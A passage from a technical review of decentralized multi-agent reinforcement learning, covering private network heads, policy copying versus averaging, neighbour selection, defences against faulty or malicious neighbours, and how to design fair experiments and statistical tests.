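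Agents should keep private the part of the network where the difference between them enters. If their sensor inputs were in different orders, a private output layer would not help much, because the conflict would start in the first layer. Pang and colleagues kept normalisation private at the input, which improved averaging for robots with different limbs. An agent whose environment calls for a different strategy may need more private layers than in either of these cases.

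Wang and colleagues kept both heads and the noise settings private together, so their results do not show which of these mattered. Since the action maps do not change the robot's physics or the reward for a given movement, a shared critic head might have worked nearly as well.

#### Reusing the trunk

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the trunk was useful to a new agent. They took the trunk from the end of a run with six maps, added random heads and trained only the heads, which contain 1,031 of the network's 69,895 parameters. The table gives the return after 0.4 million steps on standard Hopper and on a version that halves every action, which is a smaller scale than any used in the original training. The figures for training the whole network are calculated from the ratios that Wang and colleagues report.

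| Task | New network | Trunk frozen, new heads trained | Trunk and new heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Hopper | 245 ± 45 | 1,328 ± 74 | about 840 |
| Actions halved | 200 ± 23 | 701 ± 101 | about 440 |

Freezing the trunk worked best on both tasks. A likely reason, which Wang and colleagues also suggest, is that random heads at first produce misleading gradients, which damage the trunk if it isn't frozen. An agent that joins a group with private heads should therefore copy the trunk and train its own heads before it updates the trunk or contributes to the average.

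The large gain does not show that averaging made the trunk reusable. The trunk had learned from six agents over 5,000 rounds of episodes, while the new network had no earlier experience. A trunk from a single agent trained for equally long might transfer just as well, but Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison. They call the trunk a "transferable foundation model", but they tested it only on two versions of the robot it was trained on.

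### Sharing only a starting point

Agents can also differ in every layer if they share a starting policy and each adapts it. Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026), in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, use a server to find starting parameters θ that maximise the mean over agents of

Jᵢ(θ + α∇Jᵢ(θ))

This is agent i's return after one policy gradient step of size α in its own environment. The starting policy need not perform well before that step.

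In the earlier example of two doors that each gave one agent a reward of 1 and the other −1, every shared policy had a mean return of 0. If each agent has a single logit that starts at 0, so that it chooses at random, one exact gradient step with step size α = 4 moves the two logits to +2 and −2, and each agent then earns 0.76. With α = 1 each earns only 0.24, so the step size determines how far the agents can specialise.

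The agents need on the order of ε^(−3/2) rounds to reduce the squared gradient of this objective to ε. Exact training is demanding because it requires second derivatives of the return, whose estimates are very noisy. Beikmohammadi and colleagues also analyse a less demanding version without second derivatives, and prove that it can settle where the true gradient is still of order α. In navigation tasks, new agents that started from the shared policy needed about a tenth as much experience as agents that trained independently.

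One gradient step suits agents whose best policies differ only slightly. Private heads allow larger differences because each agent can train its heads for any number of steps, but these differences are limited to the private layers.

### Choosing a design

The first decision is whether agents should share all layers or keep some private. If the agents' outputs have different meanings, a private output layer is worth trying before trying to save bandwidth, because averaging mismatched output layers less often does not make the averages useful. If the agents are alike, private output layers can slow learning, since each agent has to train its own layer from its own experience alone.

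The measured results support mixing less often and building only one replica per round to save bandwidth. Both greatly reduce the data sent, and neither clearly lowered the final reward. Sending 16-bit numbers should halve the remaining data. Fetching segments from different neighbours helps when individual links are slow and several neighbours are in range at once. With one fast link, fetching a whole policy from one neighbour uses the same amount of data and avoids having to stitch segments together.

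A fixed interval is easy to run but does not adjust to how quickly the agents are changing. An agent could instead keep a copy of its policy from the last round, compare it with its current policy on stored observations, and request new parameters only when the KL divergence between the two passes a limit. This would save messages when learning has nearly stopped, but a stuck agent would not request parameters even when it could learn from a neighbour that is still improving, so a maximum interval is still sensible.

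Agents that need both designs can split only the shared trunk into segments. Keeping the heads private barely reduces the amount of data sent on its own. In the Hopper network, for example, the trunk contains 98.5% of the parameters.

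## Choosing which neighbours to learn from

A mixing round can only help if the reference policy is worth moving towards. In Yu and colleagues' method, cars take segments from random neighbours and then test the result by its policy advantage. An agent can also be selective earlier, when it chooses whose parameters to use, and several signals can guide that choice.

| Signal | What it costs | When it misleads |
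|---|---|---|
| Distance in the network | Nothing extra | Close neighbours have different tasks |
| Measured return | Steps to evaluate each policy | Some agents have easier surroundings, or all share one reward |
| Recent improvement | Evaluations before and after local training | The differences are mostly noise |
| Similarity | Comparing parameters, updates or actions | The most similar neighbour has little new to offer |
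| Agreement among messages | Extra messages or neighbours | A better but unusual policy looks like an error |

Choosing neighbours by distance is natural when agents can only communicate with those nearby. Cars that are close together drive in the same traffic, so their experience is likely to be relevant to each other. But a car on a slip road may be closest to a car on the motorway, which needs to behave differently. Always choosing the nearest k agents can also split a group. If six robots work in two distant trios and each learns from its two nearest neighbours, neither trio learns from the other.

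### Adopting policies that score well

Benjamin and Abate (2024), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, extend adoption from tables to neural networks. Their agents belong to a large population with identical rules. Each agent's reward depends on its own state and action and on how the population spreads over the states. An agent's policy is a softmax over its estimated Q-values, so the agents send the parameters of their Q-networks. One iteration has five steps:

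1. Each agent collects new experience and updates its network from it.
2. All agents act for E more steps, and each adds up its discounted rewards. This sum, σ, is the agent's estimate of its new policy's return.
3. Each agent broadcasts σ and its parameters to its neighbours.
4. Each agent draws one policy at random from its own and those it received, favouring high scores. It adopts that policy's parameters and takes over its σ.
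5. The agents repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

(In the printed algorithm, the agents still act with their old policies in step 2, but the text makes clear that they should be evaluating the new ones.)

In step 4, an agent adopts policy j with probability

exp(σⱼ/τ) / (sum of exp(σₖ/τ) over all policies k it can choose from)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the agents favour high scores. Suppose an agent's own policy scored 10 and its two neighbours' policies scored 12 and 9:

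| Temperature | Keeps its own (10) | Copies the 12 | Copies the 9 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 11% | 84% | 4% | 11.6 |
| τ = 10 | 32% | 39% | 29% | 10.5 |

To make the draw, the agent can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of these sizes, in this order, and pick a random number. If the number is 0.25, an agent using τ = 1 copies the policy that scored 12, while one using τ = 10 keeps its own. The higher temperature gives an expected score barely above the plain mean of 10.3, but it protects the agents from trusting noisy scores too much. The right temperature depends on the scale of the returns, so if all rewards are multiplied by ten, the temperature should be too.

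A good policy spreads quickly this way because copying does not dilute it. In a ring of 32 agents, the best policy can reach every agent in 16 rounds when the temperature is low. Averaging on the same ring takes 179 rounds to cut the slowest-shrinking part of the disagreement between agents tenfold.

However, the score has a limited horizon. With γ = 0.99 and E = 100, it omits later rewards that carry 37% of the total weight. A policy that accepts early losses for a late reward may therefore score badly.

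### When choosing beats a central learner

Benjamin and Abate prove that networked agents can be expected to improve faster than agents with a central learner, by comparing the two over a single iteration. After the local updates, the population has N different policies, some better than others by chance. The central learner gives one arbitrary agent's updated policy to everyone, so that policy's expected score is the mean of the N scores. Networked agents favour policies with high scores, so the policy they settle on should score above the mean.

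The theorem makes two assumptions, which Benjamin and Abate acknowledge are strong. The first is that the scores rank the policies by the return an agent would receive if the whole population followed each one. The second is that the rounds of copying leave every agent with the same policy.

The proof also needs a condition that the theorem doesn't state. It works if an agent's position in the network is unrelated to the quality of its update, or if the temperature is low enough. At a very high temperature, agents copy almost at random, and well-connected agents have an advantage. If three agents stand in a line, the middle one's policy takes over with probability 3/7, the same as its share in repeated equal averaging. If that policy scores 0 and the outer two score 1, the expected score of the winning policy is about 4/7, below the mean of 2/3.

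The central learner in this comparison is also a weak baseline because it learns from only one agent's experience, whereas the parameter sharing that Terry and colleagues tested trains one policy on the experience of all agents. The theorem therefore shows the value of choosing among updates, which a central server could also do. That value depends on how much the updates differ in quality. If their quality follows a bell curve and the scores are exact, the best of ten updates is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Benjamin and Abate suggest that networked agents gained more with neural networks than with tables because neural networks probably make the updates vary more in quality.

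The main experiments use a 100 by 100 grid. In one task, agents earn rewards for gathering anywhere. In the other, they earn rewards at any of several targets, in proportion to how many others are at the same one. Networked agents reached clearly higher average returns than independent and centrally trained agents on both tasks. Independent agents hardly improved on either task, and centrally trained agents hardly improved on the one with targets. The networked agents converged in far fewer than 100 iterations, while the earlier tabular version needed about 200 on a grid of only 16 by 16.

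These tasks reward agents for doing the same thing, which suits copying. But agreement alone cannot explain the gain, because the centrally trained agents also shared one policy. Comparing the two methods by iteration slightly favours the networked agents, because they need extra steps to evaluate and exchange policies and the central learner does not.

#### When the best score comes from being different

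Ranking neighbours correctly is hardest when a policy works only because few agents use it. Suppose ten cars choose between two roads, and each earns 1 minus the share of cars on its road. Nine take the main road and earn 0.1 each, while the tenth takes the side road and earns 0.9. If everyone copies the tenth car, all ten earn 0. The best common policy is to choose a road at random, which earns 0.45 on average, but none of the cars' scores indicated this.

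Benjamin and Abate (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, extend the method to agents that try to maximise the population's average reward. No agent can observe that average, so each estimates it. An agent sends its own reward with an identifier, passes on the rewards it receives for several rounds, and averages those it has collected, using the identifiers to avoid counting any reward twice. Benjamin and Abate prove that, under network conditions like those in the earlier theorem, learning with communication is faster than both independent and central learning. Their experiments support this in games that reward gathering and in games that reward spreading out.

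A shared reward, like the one in the traffic study, also makes adoption harder, because policies measured at the same time all get the same score. To compare the policies, the cars would have to test them one at a time, or all use the same policy during each test.

### Copying and averaging on the same task

*Neighbor-Based Decentralized Training Strategies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Malucelli, Domini and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite ranking. Its experiments trained four agents to collect items scattered over a plane. Each agent learned with deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate Q-values, and exchanged information with its two nearest neighbours. An episode ended when the team had collected everything or after 300 steps.

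In experiments by Malucelli and colleagues, averaging parameters and sharing experience both came close to central training, in which all agents shared one policy. Copying the best neighbour did no better than learning alone. The ranking was the same when they applied the trained policies to teams of 8, 16 and 32 agents. They report ten seeds per method, but also 42 training runs in total for six methods, which would be only seven each.

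The printed averaging rule cannot be right. For an agent i with neighbours j and k, it reads

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α(θⱼ + θₖ)/2

This adds the neighbours' parameters without shrinking the agent's own. If all agents have identical parameters, averaging should change nothing, but this rule multiplies every weight by 1 + α. With α = 0.1, the weights would be almost eleven times as large after 25 rounds. Malucelli, in *Neighboring-Based Strategies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis on the same task, gives a proper equal average instead:

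θᵢ ← (θᵢ + θⱼ + θₖ)/3

The printed rule is therefore probably a misprint, but anyone who wants to reuse the method should check which rule the public code applies.

The thesis also reports a different result for copying:

| | Conference paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the main comparison | 2 | 3 |
| Seeds | 10 | 4 |
| Policies an agent compares | Its neighbours' | Its neighbours' and its own |
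| Result of copying | Like learning alone | Like averaging and central training |

The differences in performance are small. After 30 training iterations, the centrally trained agents in the thesis needed about 200 steps to collect all the items, while agents that learned alone still needed a little over 210 after 50 iterations.

#### Possible reasons for the conflict

The two Bologna results may differ because of the copying rule. The rule printed in the conference paper has each agent take the best of its neighbours' policies, even if its own is better, so if the two best agents are neighbours, they swap policies. Under the thesis's rule, the best agent keeps its policy. Running both rules with the same neighbours and seeds would show how much this matters.

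Misleading scores may also have contributed. Each agent earns 100 whenever anyone collects an item it can see, so an agent may score well because its teammates are good. Benjamin and Abate's agents, by contrast, earn rewards for their own position within the population. Their populations also contain many more policies to choose from than a team of four.

A more general reason is that copying discards what the other agents have learned, whereas averaging can combine it. Suppose four agents are close to the same optimum, and the return falls by half the squared distance from it. Each agent has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 parameters. A typical agent's return is then 50 below the maximum, and the best of the four is about 43 below. Averaging the four agents' parameters gives a policy only 12.5 below the maximum, because the errors partly cancel.

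The comparison reverses if the agents have found different solutions, like the two drivers who pass an obstacle on opposite sides, because copying either one is safe. This could explain why averaging did well among four agents with a simple common task, but neither study measured how far apart the agents' policies were.

The tasks also differ in whether they reward agents for gathering or for spreading out. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because averaging and central training also make agents alike, and both did well at collecting items.

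#### Weighting the average by return

An agent can also combine the two methods by giving neighbours with higher returns more weight in the average. Malucelli tried weights proportional to return and found no clear gain over equal weights. One likely reason is that such weights are almost equal once all the agents perform well. Returns of 3,000 and 2,700, for example, give weights of 53% and 47%. The formula can also produce negative weights when some returns are negative. If the agent's return is 20 and its neighbour's is −10, the weights are 2 and −1, which move the agent away from its neighbour's parameters. A softmax avoids negative weights, but its temperature needs tuning.

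### High returns from easy surroundings

Return is a poor guide to which neighbours to learn from when agents work in different places. A robot in an empty room may succeed every time with a simple policy, while a robot among obstacles often fails with a better policy. Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Easy Clients*, using a server that averages the robots' policies. They point out that robots in easy surroundings soon stop improving but still report high returns. Weighting the average by return therefore gives the most influence to the robots with the least left to contribute.

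Their method, FedDIA, weights each robot by how much its local training has improved the shared policy. At the start of a round, every robot receives that policy and measures its average return in its own surroundings, r_before. It then trains locally and measures the return of its updated policy, r_after. The server calculates the improvement r_after − r_before, counts any decline as zero, and rescales the results so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. It also rescales r_before into a difficulty value D, which is 0 where the shared policy does best and 1 where it does worst. With I for the rescaled improvement, a robot's score is

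I × (1 + D)

and a softmax with temperature 1 turns the scores into weights. Difficulty raises a robot's weight only if the robot is improving. If no robot improves, all get equal weights.

Three robots with invented returns show the effect:

| Surroundings | Before | After | Score | FedDIA weight | Weight by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 190 | 191 | 0 | 10% | 46% |
| Some obstacles | 120 | 140 | 0.71 | 20% | 34% |
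| Many obstacles | 40 | 80 | 2 | 71% | 19% |

In the experiment, eight simulated robots had to reach a goal in a five-metre square arena. Four trained in an empty arena, two among random obstacles and two among a fixed grid of obstacles. After 60 rounds, Tun and colleagues tested the shared policies in these three settings and in two new ones. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

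| Method | Mean of all five settings | Grid of obstacles | Mean with one faulty robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedDIA | 75.5 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| Plain averaging | 68.7 | 61.4 | 55.0 |
| Weighting by return | 57.9 | 35.9 | 67.0 |
| Weighting by each robot's own growth | 56.3 | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| One robot alone among random obstacles | 68.8 | 61.1 | – |

Weighting by return was clearly worse than plain averaging when all robots worked properly. FedDIA's lead over plain averaging is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. A single robot that trained alone among random obstacles did as well as the plain average of eight, but its policy adapted less well to a simulated warehouse with new kinds of obstacles. There it succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 49% for plain averaging and 62% for FedDIA.

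It is less clear that the difficulty term helps. In a smaller test with four robots, weighting by improvement alone gave a success rate of 29.6%. Adding difficulty raised it to 36.4%, but this difference is about as large as its standard error. A slightly stronger difficulty term gave only 22.4%.

The measured improvements are also noisy, even though each robot runs 200 episodes per measurement. A robot receives a reward of 200 for reaching the goal and −40 for a collision. If it succeeds 75% of the time and collides otherwise, the measured improvement has a standard error of about 10. Late in training, when true improvements are small, rescaling the measured ones to between 0 and 1 may mostly magnify noise.

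#### Measuring improvement without a server

FedDIA can compare improvements because all the robots start each round with the same policy. Agents that mix only with neighbours start with different policies, so a large improvement may just mean that an agent started with a worse one. The method in the table that weights each robot by its own growth has this weakness. It did worse than plain averaging, but it also averages critics, so the weights may not be the only cause.

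Without a server, an agent can avoid the problem by testing a neighbour's policy in its own surroundings. The neighbour's policy and its own then face the same difficulty, and the agent learns directly whether the neighbour's policy suits its task. The test uses environment steps, and a bad policy may do damage while it runs. The agent can save steps by screening its neighbours' policies on stored observations and running only the most promising one.

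### Learning from similar agents

Similar agents are more likely to have useful policies for each other. Tun and colleagues mention a few server-based methods that use this idea. One selects agents that have room to improve and whose dynamics are close to the group's average. Another uses the distances between agents' parameters along with measured performance. There is little direct evidence on how well such rules work when agents exchange policies with neighbours.

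Distance between parameters is the easiest measure to calculate, but it can create the groups it is meant to detect. Suppose four agents have one parameter each, with values 0, 1, 4 and 5, and average only with agents less than 2 away. After one round their values are 0.5, 0.5, 4.5 and 4.5, and without further learning the two pairs never mix. This separation is useful if the pairs have different tasks, but if they drifted apart by chance, each pair loses the benefit of the other's experience.

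Agents can also have similar parameters but different tasks. Wang and colleagues' six Hopper agents had identical parameters after every full average, although their action maps differed. In such a group, the agents' updates are more informative than their parameters. If two agents start from the same parameters and local training moves them in opposite directions, their tasks probably conflict.

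Agents need to compare updates carefully because the updates are mostly noise. Suppose two agents have the same true update, but each one's noise is ten times as long as that update and spreads evenly over all parameters. The cosine similarity between their measured updates is then about 0.01, where 1 would mean the same direction. For a network with 68,000 parameters, two unrelated updates would typically have a cosine similarity within 0.004 of zero. The similarity is therefore detectable, but agents should compare updates over several rounds before excluding a neighbour.

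An agent can measure how similar a neighbour's policy is to its own by comparing the actions the two policies choose on stored observations, even if their networks order their hidden units differently. But an agent learns nothing from a neighbour that chooses identical actions. It gains most from a neighbour that has the same task but has learned something different, so task similarity is a better criterion than policy similarity.

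### Faulty and malicious neighbours

A broken sensor, a bad radio link or a deliberate attack can produce harmful parameters. Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if it can take any form, including deception. Plain averaging does not protect against Byzantine faults. If five agents send the values 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 9.0 for the same weight, the average is 1.89.

A common remedy is the trimmed mean. For each parameter, the agent discards the F highest and F lowest values and averages the rest. With F = 1, the example gives 0.12. An attacker can still shift the result by sending values just inside the normal range. Trimming each weight separately also combines weights from different agents into one network, which can fail in the same way as a network stitched from segments. If a single agent has found a better policy, trimming may discard the parameters that make it better.

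#### Checking messages by a second route

In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) use multiple copies of each message to identify false ones. Their agents keep their policies private but exchange the parameters of their critics and of a model that predicts the team's average reward. Each agent sends these parameters to its neighbours, who pass them on to their own neighbours. A receiver accepts a set of parameters only if enough identical copies arrive by different routes.

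Two agents have one route for a direct link and another for each neighbour they have in common. Suppose an attacker can alter at most F transmissions at each time step across the whole network. The guarantee requires a number r greater than 2F such that:

- every pair of agents has either at least r routes or at most r − 2F − 1
- the pairs with at least r routes connect the whole group

Receivers then accept parameters that arrive in at least r − F identical copies. For F = 1 and r = 3, every pair must have at least three routes or none, and receivers need two matching copies. An attacker who can alter one transmission can produce only one false copy, so receivers never accept it. Because no pair can have an intermediate number of routes, two agents either accept each other's messages or both reject them, which keeps the mixing matrix doubly stochastic.

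Lee and Panagou prove that the critics and reward models then converge to the same values as they would without an attack, if both are linear. Each agent's policy settles at a stable point of the usual learning process. Earlier methods guaranteed only that agents would end up near the attack-free result. In tests with ten agents that had to form a circle, the new method matched training without attacks, while a trimmed mean and another defence earned lower rewards. These agents used small neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

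The network condition is hard to meet. In a ring of five or more agents, no pair has more than one route, so the guarantee does not cover even one altered message. Linking r central agents to every other agent always meets the condition, but for ten agents this takes 24 of the 45 possible links when F = 1 and 35 when F = 2. Cars on a road could rarely maintain that many links.

Passing on every message also multiplies the data sent. If nine cars in range of one another passed on 272-kilobyte policies this way, each would receive about 17 megabytes per round. They could instead pass on a short cryptographic fingerprint of each policy, because receivers only need to check whether the copies match. The filter would work for policy parameters, but the convergence proof would not apply to averaging them.

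#### False parameters and false returns

The guarantee covers only attacks on messages. Lee and Panagou assume that every agent is honest and follows the protocol. If an agent itself sends harmful parameters, all the copies match and its neighbours accept the parameters.

Adoption by return is especially vulnerable to dishonest agents. In the example with scores of 10, 12 and 9, a neighbour that falsely reports 100 instead of 9 is almost certain to be copied at either temperature. Under Benjamin and Abate's rule, agents that copy a policy also copy its score, so the false score can get the policy copied again in the next round, and the policy can spread through the whole network before any agent measures it again. A lucky score from an honest agent can have the same effect, although it usually does less harm.

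FedDIA would be open to the same kind of deception, since the server relies on the returns that robots report. In the test with a faulty robot, the robot took random actions during training but reported its returns truthfully. FedDIA's success rate did not fall, but plain averaging's fell from 68.7% to 55.0%. Weighting by return did nine points better with the faulty robot than without it, which is hard to explain and suggests that results vary more between runs than three seeds can show.

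Receivers are safest when they judge policies themselves, either in a short trial or by estimating the policy advantage from their own data, because a sender then gains nothing from a false claim. A policy that behaves well in ordinary situations but badly in rare ones could still pass.

### When everyone copies the same agent

Adoption can also fail when all agents are honest and all scores are correct, because copying reduces the number of different policies in the group. In Malucelli's main comparison, each of the four agents had the other three as neighbours, so after every exchange all four had the same policy and continued learning from it. If that policy was near a poor local optimum, no agent had an alternative.

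Copying reduces variety even when no policy is better than another. Suppose ten agents can all reach each other and their policies score equally, so each agent copies one of the ten at random. On average, about a third of the policies disappear in the first round, and only one is left after about 18 rounds. Between rounds, local learning creates new differences, but these are variations on the surviving policy, so a completely different strategy is unlikely to return.

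Two findings suggest that slower spreading can help. Malucelli found that copying worked slightly better with fewer neighbours, although the final results were almost the same, and attributes the improvement to agents exploring more varied strategies. Benjamin and Abate found that shorter communication ranges helped agents converge in one class of games, and that agents with these shorter ranges still did better than independent ones.

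Agents can slow the loss of variety by copying less often, raising the temperature, or switching only when a neighbour's score is higher by more than the measurement error. They can also store a few old policies, which take up little space, and test one again if progress stops. If the team needs different roles, agents should copy only from others in the same role, because even a perfect score does not measure whether a second agent would be useful in a role that is already filled.

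## Testing whether mixing helped

A team may do better with mixing because averaging cancels noise, because its agents pick up one good neighbour's policy, or only because someone tuned its settings more carefully. The learning curve could look the same in all three cases. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) gives a single-agent example. On a small grid task, an agent with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than one without. But memory also let the agent count steps, which was useful because every episode ended after 32 steps. When a memory-free network of the same size received the step number as an input, it came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory.

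### Baselines that isolate one cause

An experimenter can find out where a gain comes from by training the same team in five ways: with each agent learning alone, with plain averaging, with the selective rule, with adoption (selection without averaging), and with one centrally trained policy for all agents.

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging and learning alone | Whether blending parameters helps at all |
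| Selective mixing and plain averaging | Whether testing policies and limiting the step helps |
| Selective mixing and adoption | Whether blending adds anything to choosing a good policy |
| Central policy and learning alone | Whether one policy, trained on everyone's experience, suits these agents |
| Plain averaging and central policy | What the team loses by averaging separate copies |

If the central policy does well but plain averaging does badly, one policy suits the agents and the problem is how they average. If both end up worse than learning alone after long training, the agents probably need different policies. These comparisons require the central and averaged policies to have the same inputs. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, by Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, a shared network also receives each agent's identity,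 which lets agents take different roles. An averaged policy could fail just because it lacks that input.

The comparison should include adoption, where an agent copies a neighbour's policy outright, because copying can produce a gain without any blending. Benjamin and Abate prove, under several assumptions, that even one round of copying better neighbours improves on independent learning. For a fair comparison, adoption should use the same test for accepting policies as selective mixing. A further run that accepts every policy, but moves towards it with the same small weights as selective mixing, separates the effect of the test from the effect of the step size.

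All versions should run in the same program. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) compared published results for one popular algorithm on the same StarCraft map. The results differed between papers even when the game version and training time matched, so published numbers are a poor substitute for rerunning a baseline.

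### Equal budgets

Every agent should get the same number of environment steps, including any that the method uses to evaluate policies. If mixing agents learn for 1,000 steps per round and test their neighbours' policies for another 200, agents that learn alone should get 1,200. These extra steps recur in every round. In the system of Tun and colleagues, for example, each robot runs test episodes before and after local training. Test episodes that only measure the result, without influencing learning, need not count if every method gets the same number.

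*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting performance against steps rather than episodes. This matters in the traffic study because a collision ends the episode. A car that crashes after 300 of 1,500 steps gets a fifth of the experience of a full episode.

The results should report communication separately, for example as the megabytes each agent received before the team reached a given return. Each method should also get its own tuning search of equal size, because averaging reduces noise and so may work best with a larger step size than independent learning. Reveron-Fonseca chose learning rates on three random seeds and then excluded those seeds from the final comparison, which prevents a lucky tuning run from counting as evidence.

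### Before and after a single round

Learning curves combine the effects of many rounds. To test one round directly, save every agent's parameters just before and just after it, stop all learning, and make two comparisons with the return before the round:

- Give one agent its mixed parameters and leave all the others with their old ones. The change in return is the effect of that agent's blend.
- Give all agents their mixed parameters. The change in return is the effect of the whole round.

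When both cars at the crossing moved most of the way towards always yielding, their reward fell from 0.32 to 0.27. If only one car had used its mixed policy, the reward would have risen to 0.70. The harm therefore comes from poor coordination, and the cars should try mixing one at a time. If the reward had fallen with only one car mixed, the mixed policy itself would more likely be the problem.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose a round of mixing makes all drivers pass each other on the right instead of the left. A driver who switched alone would cause collisions, but the team loses nothing if everyone switches together. When agents act in separate copies of a task, one of the comparisons is enough, because the agents cannot affect each other.

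Changing one agent at a time is also useful when all agents receive the same reward. Since only one policy differs, a fall in the team's return shows whose blend caused it.

#### How many episodes to run

Returns vary between episodes, so a few episodes prove little. It helps to run the old and new policies from the same starting positions with the same random seeds, and to analyse the difference within each pair. Reveron-Fonseca gives the standard formula for the number of pairs:

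n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s²/δ²

Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the smallest change that matters. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size δ. If s is 20 and a drop of 5 matters, the test needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/5)², or about 126 pairs. Detecting a drop of 2.5 would take about 500 pairs.

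Pairing helps because some of the luck cancels. If returns under both policies have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, then

s² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With σ = 20 and ρ = 0.5, s is 20, as in the example. If the episodes were unrelated, s would be 28, and each policy would need about 250 episodes instead of 126.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the correlation between paired runs in a simulated economy, comparing tax policies with and without a basic income on 22 shared seeds. Most correlations were above 0.9, and the lowest was 0.68. Pairing turned an inconclusive effect on wealth inequality into a clear one. Pairing doesn't reduce variance when the correlation is zero, and increases it when the correlation is negative. It may work less well in traffic, where one different braking decision can change everything that follows, so a short pilot should measure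 the correlation first.

For nine cars, the full test needs 11 versions of the team: one before mixing, nine with a single car mixed, and one with all cars mixed. Running each version for 126 episodes of 1,500 steps takes about 2.1 million steps in total, while a whole training run on the figure-eight road takes at most 450,000. The test is therefore practical only for a few selected rounds in a simulator. Running nine separate tests at the 5% level also raises the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 37%. Dividing the level by nine corrects this, but raises the number of pairs needed per test to about 210.

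### Drops that recover

A lower return right after mixing does not always mean the round did harm. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, studied a similar drop in supervised federated learning with a server, where each participant classified images in a different style. Averaging sharply reduced accuracy on the participants' own images, and local training then restored it. The averaged networks represented images of the same class less consistently, an effect that grew from layer to layer, and their final layers no longer fitted the features they received. A policy could get worse in the same way and still keep something useful from its neighbours, which would show after a few local training steps.

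Copying the whole team just before a round makes it possible to test whether mixing helped. One copy mixes, the other skips the round, and both then take the same number of local steps. For example, mixing might cut the return from 100 to 80, but the mixed team might reach 110 before the next round while the other team reaches 104. The round would then have raised the return by 6. If the mixed team had only got back to 100, its local steps would have gone into repairing the damage from mixing, and its return would be 4 below the other team's.

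Agents that do real work while they learn also lose reward during the recovery. If both returns in the example change at a steady rate, the mixed team averages 95 over the interval and the other team averages 102, even though mixing produces a better policy by the end.

When the team is tested matters for the same reason. Testing this team right after the mixing round would give 80, and testing it just before the next one would give 110. Anyone publishing a learning curve should therefore report when in the cycle the tests took place. In deployment, an agent should keep using its old parameters until the mixed policy performs as well.

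### Losses behind a rising average

Results should include each agent's Δᵢ, its return with mixing minus its return when learning alone, because an average can hide individual losses. If eight agents gain 5 each and a ninth loses 22, the average still rises by 2. He and Joshi report performance in the worst round as well as the average and final returns, which helps to reveal temporary collapses.

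*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes confidence intervals from tolerance intervals. A confidence interval shows how precisely an experiment has measured the mean, and it narrows as the number of runs grows. A tolerance interval covers a chosen share of individual agents, so it stays wide if some agents do much worse than others. In traffic control, anyone responsible for each car, rather than for average traffic speed, needs the tolerance interval.

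The worst result for any agent in a table may be due to noise. If mixing has no effect on any of nine agents and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2, the lowest measured effect will still be about −3 on average. Testing that agent again on new episodes shows whether the loss is real.

Rare accidents are harder to measure. For safety-critical tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting the worst case and the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of episodes. Even 126 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 2.4%. An averaged critic cannot replace these tests. In *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization*, Millard, Alm and colleagues (2026) used a server to average critics that predict the whole range of possible returns, and found that averaging could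 blur distinct outcomes together and make bad ones less visible.

### How many training runs to use

The 126 pairs test one round in one training run. An experiment needs several training runs with different seeds to show that a method works in general. The agents within a run do not count as separate runs, because mixing makes their results depend on each other.

More test episodes cannot replace more runs. Suppose true performance has a standard deviation of 10 between runs, and returns have a standard deviation of 40 between episodes of the same run. With 100 episodes per run, the variance of a run's measured score is 10² + 40²/100 = 116. Doubling the number of episodes reduces that variance only to 108, while doubling the number of runs halves the variance of the average score across runs.

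Studies of mixing usually use three to five runs. Yu and colleagues used five, while Tun and colleagues and the study of six Hopper robots used three, but the item-collection paper reports ten. Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found no clear standard for the number of runs. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten runs, 32 episodes at each evaluation and 95% confidence intervals.

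Five paired runs are too few for a sign test, which counts how often each method wins. If mixing has no effect, each paired difference is equally likely to favour either method, so all five will favour the same one in 2 of 32 cases, or 6%. The test therefore can't reach the 5% level even if mixing wins every time. A t-test can, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed. With five pairs, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the differences. Comparing averages without any interval is even less reliable. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), doing this with five runs per Atari game can make random noise look like an improvement about half of the time.

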